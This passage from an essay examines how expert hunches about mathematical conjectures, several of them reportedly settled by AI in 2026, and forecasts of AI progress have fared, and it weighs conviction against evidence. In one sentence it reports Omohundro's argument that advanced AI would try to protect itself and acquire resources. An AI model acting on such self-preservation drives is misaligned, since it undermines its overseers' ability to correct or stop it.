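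Not everyone shared the hunch. When Virginia Vassilevska Williams asked Strassen whether 2 was achievable, he answered, "no, no, no, no, no". He was right, although his earlier hunch about eight multiplications had been wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls being sceptical whenever colleagues expressed extreme confidence in 2. He had noticed that they had no strong argument for it, although he had none for a higher number either.

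### Two problems that seemed hard to speed up

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −3, 1, 2, 6, 9, for example, −7, 1 and 6 do. For a list of n numbers, trying every set of three takes a number of steps proportional to n³. A faster method sorts the list and then, for each number, works inwards from both ends looking for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map, and the standard methods take about n³ steps for n places.

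In decades of work, computer scientists had improved these methods only slightly. Many therefore adopted the hypotheses that no method could reduce either exponent, even by a tiny amount. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the first figure is only about 1 per cent smaller than n², and the new methods have such large fixed overheads that they are of no practical use yet.

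About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had drafted his reasons for believing them, and he published the draft unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons for 3SUM were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he said was not mathematical evidence, and that it was his opinion. He gave the same two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. He found a third reason for P ≠ NP more compelling. Thousands of problems in NP are equivalent, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Only 15 to 20 problems were equivalent to 3SUM, and he wished it had a similarly powerful theorem. He could therefore already see that his hunch about 3SUM was less secure than his belief that P ≠ NP.

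Support also came from proofs about restricted methods. For example, 3SUM needs about n² steps if each step can only compare a combination of three of the numbers with zero. But later researchers showed that allowing combinations of six reduces the number of comparisons to not much more than n, so the n² requirement came largely from the restriction. Like Newcomb's calculation about wings, these proofs were correct but didn't cover all methods.

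The new method builds on known techniques. Researchers already knew how to convert both problems into finding triangles in a network, and how to find the triangles by calculating selected entries in a product of two matrices. The AI model Claude took a multiplication method from 1982 and left out the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had a good hunch about what to try, but their similar attempts used other matrix identities and failed.

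### Hunches that proofs confirmed

Surprises attract more attention than confirmations, so it would be unfair to judge mathematicians by these cases alone. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Riemann, who in 1859 called his hypothesis "very probable" and said he had put aside the search for a proof after some brief, unsuccessful attempts. The proof of November 2026 showed he was right.

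A few days later Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers. For a 2-by-2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. In larger grids both contain an enormous number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson had also made a successful prediction. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that rules out one kind of advantage for quantum computers over ordinary ones, and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) announces its proof.

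In October, by contrast, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the number of steps needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, says he was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted it for years, says he felt vindicated.

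| What many experts expected | Were they right? |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes |
| The permanent has no shortcut | Yes |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | Yes |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | No, it is 9/4 |
| No method for 3SUM beats the exponent 2 | No |
| No method for shortest paths beats the exponent 3 | No |
| The exponential time hypothesis is true | No |

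The seven are famous problems that AI happened to solve in one season, and a single algorithm refuted two of the hypotheses, so three out of seven is not a general success rate. The sceptics' successes need the same caution, because almost every conjecture has some doubters, and whenever a conjecture turns out to be false, somebody can say they expected it.

The cases differ in how much evidence the experts had. Before the proof, computers had checked more than ten trillion of the values that the Riemann hypothesis is about, and any one of them could have refuted it. This sort of evidence can mislead. Mathematicians had checked the Mertens conjecture, another claim about whole numbers, for billions of cases before Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. But checking cases still gives better evidence than experts had for the 3SUM hypothesis, which was mainly that nobody had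 found a faster method. An improvement of only 0.0008 in the exponent was also enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, while refuting Valiant's conjecture would have required a far greater improvement.

### Is a proof of P ≠ NP near?

P ≠ NP is more like Valiant's conjecture in this respect. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 comparisons, one for each pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every problem of this kind in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

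Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson gave figures for his credence in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 when Valiant's conjecture was proved. Going from 97 to 95 per cent changes the odds from about 32:1 to 19:1, so he was treating the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. No one could calculate such a ratio, so it is still an intuition, but stating it as a number makes it possible to question it.

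They disagree about when a proof will come. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far away. Eight days later, Fortnow repeated his long-held prediction that neither people nor machines would find one in his lifetime.

Aaronson's feeling comes from the results of the preceding days. People had long regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, and he thought the new proofs avoided a known obstacle to earlier attempts. He was even more impressed by the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is greater than 2, because he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. But that proof could mean either that P ≠ NP is now within reach, or that Aaronson was wrong about the relative difficulty of the two problems and P ≠ NP is still far off.

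Fortnow's reason is that a proof has to show that *every* efficient method fails, including every possible neural network, and nobody really understands why neural networks work so well. He sees no good approach, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon. However, the theorem about matrix multiplication also rules out every faster method, at least among those that use ordinary arithmetic. Ruling out methods for problems in NP may be much harder, because they can manipulate data in any way, but the size of the class isn't a decisive objection. Fortnow's argument is mostly a survey of known approaches, and AI has recently surprised him. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he didn't imagine that AI would be finding proofs itself within five years.

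A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months. If so, Fortnow should be no more confident that AI will fail to solve the problem soon than that people will fail to solve it in the next few centuries. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Someone might once have said that nobody could ever rule out every denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually did. Patrick's argument assumes that more research of the kind AI can do would be enough. Fortnow doubts this because he thinks the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

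Aaronson and Fortnow have had little chance to learn to predict when a conjecture will be proved, because few famous conjectures are proved during one career, and AI has changed how quickly this happens. Gasarch gives his own record in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof of the unique games conjecture, another well-known problem in the field, by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was correct. At the start of 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, and the proof arrived about seven months later. One week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Yudkowsky in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson and Fortnow's shared belief that P ≠ NP therefore deserves much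 more weight than either man's sense of when someone will prove it.

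## How expert judgements about AI have fared

People have made AI forecasts with dates for about seventy years, so we can now check many of them. Early forecasts came from individuals, who usually gave a date or a flat denial. In the 2010s researchers began to survey their colleagues regularly. In 2022 forecasters gave probabilities in a large tournament, which the organisers have since partly scored.

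### Dartmouth and Herbert Simon

The four people who wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955 were as expert as anyone could be in a field that barely existed. John McCarthy was a mathematician who studied thought processes, and Marvin Minsky had worked with neural networks. Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) try to reconstruct why they expected a significant advance from one summer's work. All four were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving the model until it was useful. Language and abstraction looked like more problems of that kind. Computers were also doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to expect that understanding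 an English sentence would be harder.

There were some grounds for doubt even then. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, anyone who expected computers like this to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

They judge that the proposal was very wrong, because in 2014 machines still hadn't mastered any of the abilities it listed. This is a little harsh, since the proposal promised an advance on "one or more" of the problems, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the meeting with a program that could prove theorems in elementary logic. Machines now also use language and solve many problems that once only people could solve, so the proposal's conjecture has done better than its timetable.

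Simon's own forecasts were bolder. In 1957 he and Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it, and they still can't do all of it. Simon explained expert intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns, but the arrival of thinking machines had no precedent from which anyone could have learned such patterns.

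### What Dreyfus got right

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report called *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He thought that AI research went through a cycle of early successes, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He was right about that, and about much else:

| Dreyfus's claim in 1965 | How it has fared |
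|---|---|
| The current optimism would fade | Held |
| Programs would struggle with ambiguity and context | Held for decades |
| People recognise objects largely through unconscious processes | Held |
| Computers might be near the limit of what they could do | Failed |
| Intelligent machines would have to be non-digital | Failed for much intellectual work |

Armstrong and colleagues also give Dreyfus credit for saying that decent chess computers were a long way off. Whether he was right depends on what counts as decent, because a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

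Dreyfus's successes came from observing closely how people use skills. In the sentence "The box was in the pen", an example from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, most people see that the pen must be a playpen without looking up the meanings of "pen" and eliminating those too small to hold a box. Dreyfus noticed that much of human skill is like this, while AI researchers were trying to write it all down as rules.

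His failures came from the argument he built on this insight, which was roughly:

1. People understand language and recognise objects without following explicit rules.
2. Digital computers can only follow explicit rules.
3. Therefore digital computers will never do these things well.

Dreyfus's argument uses the word "rules" in two senses. In the first premise it means rules about language, such as a rule for telling one kind of pen from another, and in the second it means the instructions a computer carries out. A language model runs on such instructions, but it learned to handle sentences about pens from examples, not from a rule about language. Dreyfus had a good reason to think that the methods of 1965 would fail, but he mistook it for a reason why digital computers would fail.

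Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues don't accept this, because his 1965 report concluded that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital ones.

A careful reader in 1965 would probably have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. The group had built the field's tools, and Dreyfus was an outsider who ridiculed the people he was criticising. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists should have been less certain, and should have watched to see whether the cycle Dreyfus described would repeat. They don't conclude that people should listen to outsiders, who are usually wrong.

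### Sorting and scoring the predictions

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement as a prediction if some future event could show it to be false. They divide predictions about AI into four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give a date for a milestone, as Simon did.
- **Scenarios** say what will follow if something happens, for example that cheap human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
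- **Plans** say that a particular method will work, such as scanning a brain and simulating it.
- **Issues and metastatements** describe a difficulty with some approach or with the whole field, and include claims of impossibility.

They also sort predictions by how people reach them. Some people use a causal model, extend a trend without explaining it, or compare AI with a group of past cases. Others rely on a philosophical argument, an expert's judgement or a non-expert's. Most predictions mix these methods, and the classification helps to show which part a prediction mainly depends on. For example, a forecaster may extend the trend in computing power to 2040 and predict human-level AI for that year. The trend may be well established, but the claim that this much computing power will be enough is only the forecaster's judgement.

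A related distinction is between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that people already know how to do and only need to fund, so its length is fairly predictable. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. If human-level AI needs only grind, a predicted date might be useful. Armstrong and colleagues' example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved.

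One test of timelines used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made.

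As with the 20-sided die, a predicted date that keeps receding doesn't prove bad reasoning. The spread of dates is stronger evidence against the experts' judgement, because if experts with much the same evidence give dates that are typically decades apart, most of them must be far off, even if one turns out to be right.

Predictions that people choose to publish may also be bolder than the ones they keep to themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published many predictions, described the world of 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong and colleagues divided this description into 172 statements for nine volunteers to check, allowing two extra years. The volunteers judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is a good score for detailed predictions ten years ahead, but Kurzweil scored 102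 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in investigations he commissioned himself. Armstrong and colleagues therefore put more trust in his method of extending trends in computing than in his assessment of its accuracy.

Armstrong and colleagues' remaining case studies examined philosophical arguments. John Searle argued that computers understand nothing. He also thought that researchers were fooling themselves by giving symbols names like "block", as if the program then knew what a block was. This suggested that such programs wouldn't grow into general ones, and they didn't. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had shown that this could happen, but not that it was very likely.

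### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey avoids some of the problems with published predictions because it includes people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked roughly 170 experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

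Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has since led a larger series of surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results. The newest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures.

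| Survey | Researchers | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These questions set a higher standard than human-level AI. Machines have to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers", without help, and the work includes physical jobs such as surgery and wiring a house.

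About 15 per cent of the people Grace contacted took part in 2023, and 10 per cent in 2024. She pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views won't be much more likely to reply. Portfolio notes that the latest sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates.

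The researchers have been wrong about some nearer milestones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could arguably already write such programs and certainly could by 2024.

### A gap of 69 years

In 2023, the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks (the two right-hand columns of the table). The two dates should be nearly the same, with occupations no later than tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

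Grace and colleagues asked some respondents the task question and others the occupation question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But they assigned the questions at random across a large sample, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions, and the difference in their answers must come mainly from the questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question can't have meant that, because both versions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", though some may have ignored the instruction.

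Grace and colleagues suggest other causes. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the others had to consider four particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have mattered a great deal, because someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

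There was another effect of wording within each question. Half of the respondents gave the chance of success by certain years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached certain levels. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the answers before any processing:

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
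| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

The first column is inconsistent by itself. Respondents who estimated the chance of success within 20 years gave 30 per cent, while those who estimated the time until a 50 per cent chance gave 20 years. The first row is worse, since changing "task" to "occupation" lowered the estimated chance from 30 per cent to 2 per cent.

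Most of the respondents seem to have made up an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If they had already worked out when such machines would arrive, changes like these would have made little difference. This is understandable, because their work gives them no practice at such forecasts, but it means that a result like "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" depends on both the researchers and the wording of the question.

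The 2047 date also hides how much the researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 may not be a date that anyone gave. Adamczewski found that estimates of the chance of full automation of occupations by 2100 fell into two clusters, one near 0 and the other near 100 per cent, so an average describes neither group. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used medians instead of averages, the date for even odds became 2073. In the same analysis, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60 per cent.

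Grace has kept the survey wording almost the same, so changes in the forecasts over time are more informative than any single date. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers surveyed had evidently seen something they didn't expect. The date has moved earlier in every round, although each year without human-level AI should, other things being equal, push it later. Forecasters who can predict that their next estimate will be earlier should revise their current one now.

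### What the tournaments found

Surveys of this kind rarely let anyone check how good the respondents' probabilities were. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that, for example, about seven in ten of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen. To measure this, someone has to collect many forecasts and wait until the outcomes are known.

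The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. In it, 169 people answered up to 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which the institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

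Superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests. Across these four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

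One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Four in the same direction look like stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because language models improving faster than people expected could explain all of them.

The experts may have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they knew more about AI. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

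Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question the experts would score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95. If the AI systems had failed, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.0005. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to everything therefore does well on most questions but very badly on the few that matter most.

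### The later panel

The institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In the panel's early results, the experts gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved little more than a year after the experts answered.

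In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that can do at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine professionals in ten and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

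The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which they gave a median chance of 80 per cent. A person who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent, half of 80. On the same assumption, the experts' chance of AGI rises from 50 per cent by 2050 to 75 per cent by 2065. The person's overall chance would reach 50 per cent when this conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent, some time in the late 2050s.

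In 2025 one survey question gave the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would later pick each description, but the institute reported their answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report, as a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

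AI is already progressing faster than the panel forecast for the near future. One measure of progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system can complete 80 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

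### Experts, forecasters and trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, the experts and the superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat either the simple assumption that nothing would change or the simple assumption that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat assuming that the trend would continue.

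Trends also did well in a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who made forecasts at about the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
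| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores relied on a sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend in earlier scores. But extending a trend also gives wrong forecasts when the pace changes suddenly. Many people who forecast revenue assumed it would keep doubling or tripling each year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

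Leaders of AI companies have forecast recent progress surprisingly well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Company leaders can see unreleased systems, which gives them better evidence than other people have. But they also have an interest in sounding optimistic, and 18 months of unusually fast progress would make any optimist's forecasts look more accurate.

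This does not make a trend line a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive. A trend can show what score a system may reach next year, but someone still has to decide which score would amount to doing the whole job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge this problem in their own forecasts, which originally extended METR's trend in task length. They wanted to know when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but it was unclear which task length, if any, would correspond to that point. Formal models have the same difficulty. Grace and colleagues list several whose dates for even odds range from 2052 to after the year 3000, so anyone who follows Armstrong and colleagues' advice to prefer models to judgement still needs a good deal of judgement to choose a model.

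### Whether and when

Simon was wrong about when machines would do people's work, and Dreyfus was wrong about whether digital machines could do much of it. These errors need different corrections. By 2022, experts were expecting many advances later than they came, so adding several decades to their dates, a natural correction after Simon's failure, would have made their forecasts worse.

Errors about whether machines can do something are harder to count fairly, because one success refutes a claim that they can't, but continued failure never proves it. The number of refuted claims is therefore weak evidence about the ones that remain.

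Surveys have mostly avoided asking whether human-level AI is possible. When Grace and colleagues asked for the number of years until a 50 per cent chance of full automation, someone who thought it impossible had no proper answer to give. In Adamczewski's figures, the median answer is 70 years but the mean is about 784,000, because a few people, some of whom may have meant "never", gave enormous numbers.

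A more recent survey, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, did let respondents answer that AGI could not be built. The 103 respondents had published AI research or contributed to it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only four of them (3.9 per cent) gave that answer, while 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed. But 52.4 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 per cent were confident that current methods were enough. The sample is small, and people who work on AI are probably more likely than others to think AGI is possible.

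In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts likewise disagreed about the next few years but agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI existed. For 2030, the superforecasters gave 1 per cent and the AI experts, only five of them, gave 9 per cent. For 2100, they gave about 75 and 87 per cent respectively.

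Nobody can yet say which group was better calibrated about AGI, and their records on other questions don't help much. In the tournament, people's accuracy about the near future was unrelated to how dangerous they thought the next 80 years would be. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later.

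The question about Bostrom will have its first answer in 2030. If he says that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99/91, or about 1.09, which is very weak evidence.

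## What conviction adds, and what it does not

Someone who might build human-level AI has to decide whether to spend years on the attempt, while someone answering a survey about it only has to give a probability. The best-known builders have often sounded more certain than the evidence justified. Their certainty helps to explain what they did, but it may not be a reason for anyone else to agree with them.

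Believing a claim, assigning it a probability and committing resources to it are different things. A healthy woman of forty might put her chance of dying within a year at 0.1 per cent. She doesn't believe it will happen, and she books next summer's holiday, but she also pays for life insurance. Similarly, an inventor can work for ten years on a machine that she thinks will probably fail.

### The shipowner and the climber

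In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts it is safe, but talks himself out of his doubts by reflecting that it has survived many storms. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, even though his belief was sincere, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

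One of his reasons is that someone who strongly believes one side of a question, or even wants to, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. This applies directly to inventors, since an inventor who is certain that a wing will hold has little reason to load it with sandbags to test it.

The rule leaves room for bold projects, because Clifford also says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief. By acting and watching what happens, they get the evidence that may justify it later. He would have let an inventor test a glider, but not sell tickets for it based only on a feeling that it would fly.

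The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), thought Clifford too afraid of error. James argued that people want to believe truths as well as avoid falsehoods, and that someone who believes nothing without proof will miss many truths. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James let feeling decide only when the evidence can't and the choice is a "genuine option", which means that both answers seem possible to the person, the person can't avoid choosing, and the choice is important.

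His most persuasive examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If each passenger believed the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

In another essay, *The Sentiment of Rationality*, James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. If he trusts himself he will probably make it, but if he hesitates he may lose his nerve and fall. Suppose that confidence raises his chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. Feeling certain is then the most useful state of mind for him, but it is not accurate, because one confident climber in five still falls.

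Confidence helps the climber only because the gap is narrow enough to jump. If it were twelve metres wide, he would fall however confident he was, since nobody has ever jumped even nine metres. An inventor's confidence may keep her working, and so affect whether people have the machine by a given date, but it can't affect whether the laws of nature allow the machine. James accepted this limit. He wrote that in dealing with nature people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and advised them to wait for evidence about such questions.

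### A long shot worth taking

Like the chemist with a 2 per cent hunch, an inventor can pursue an idea without believing in it. If a project costs 2 and has a 5 per cent chance of a gain of 100, its expected profit is

0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3

The project is worth taking on even though it will fail 19 times in 20. It breaks even at a 2 per cent chance of success, so two partners who estimate that chance at 3 per cent and 30 per cent should both join, provided they can afford to lose the money.

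A cheap test improves the bet. Suppose a test costs 0.5, a quarter of the budget, and that every sound design passes it while 80 per cent of unsound ones fail. The chance of passing is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 per cent, and the inventor spends the remaining 1.5 only if the design passes. Her expected cost falls to 0.5 + 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.86, and her expected profit rises to 4.14. A pass also raises her credence that the design is sound from 5 per cent to 0.05 ÷ 0.24, or about 21 per cent. An inventor who is already certain would see no point in paying for the test.

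But the attempt may take ten years of someone's life, and few people can work that long on something they expect to fail. Business founders do tend to be confident. In a survey of nearly 3,000 founders that Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published in 1988, 81 per cent put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. This doesn't show that they needed the confidence. Elon Musk has said that he gave his rocket company SpaceX less than one chance in ten when he started it, although people who succeed may remember their chances as worse than they thought at the time.

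Sorenson (2024), in *Theory, Search, and Learning*, suggests that firm assumptions both hinder and help the search for a solution. They slow learning, because people ignore or explain away results that don't fit. But they also keep people searching after early failures, which matters most for complex problems, where a small flaw can make a good idea look hopeless. His example of slower learning is a game in which teams have 18 minutes to build a tower of dry spaghetti that will hold up a marshmallow. Architects and engineers do best. Kindergarten children come next, ahead of lawyers and business graduates, apparently because the children aren't sure how strong spaghetti is and start testing it at once. Sorenson offers these ideas as conjectures, and the game only illustrates them.

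### Did the Wrights believe ahead of the evidence?

Felin and Holweg (2024) make a stronger case for conviction in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that new knowledge depends on "data-belief asymmetry", which means holding a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence or even contradicts it. Their main example is the Wright brothers. Flying machines had failed for centuries, Otto Lilienthal had died in his glider, and Le Conte and Newcomb had argued that powered flight was impossible. Felin and Holweg conclude that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". The Wrights believed in it anyway, so they looked for the causes of earlier failures, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and produced new data.

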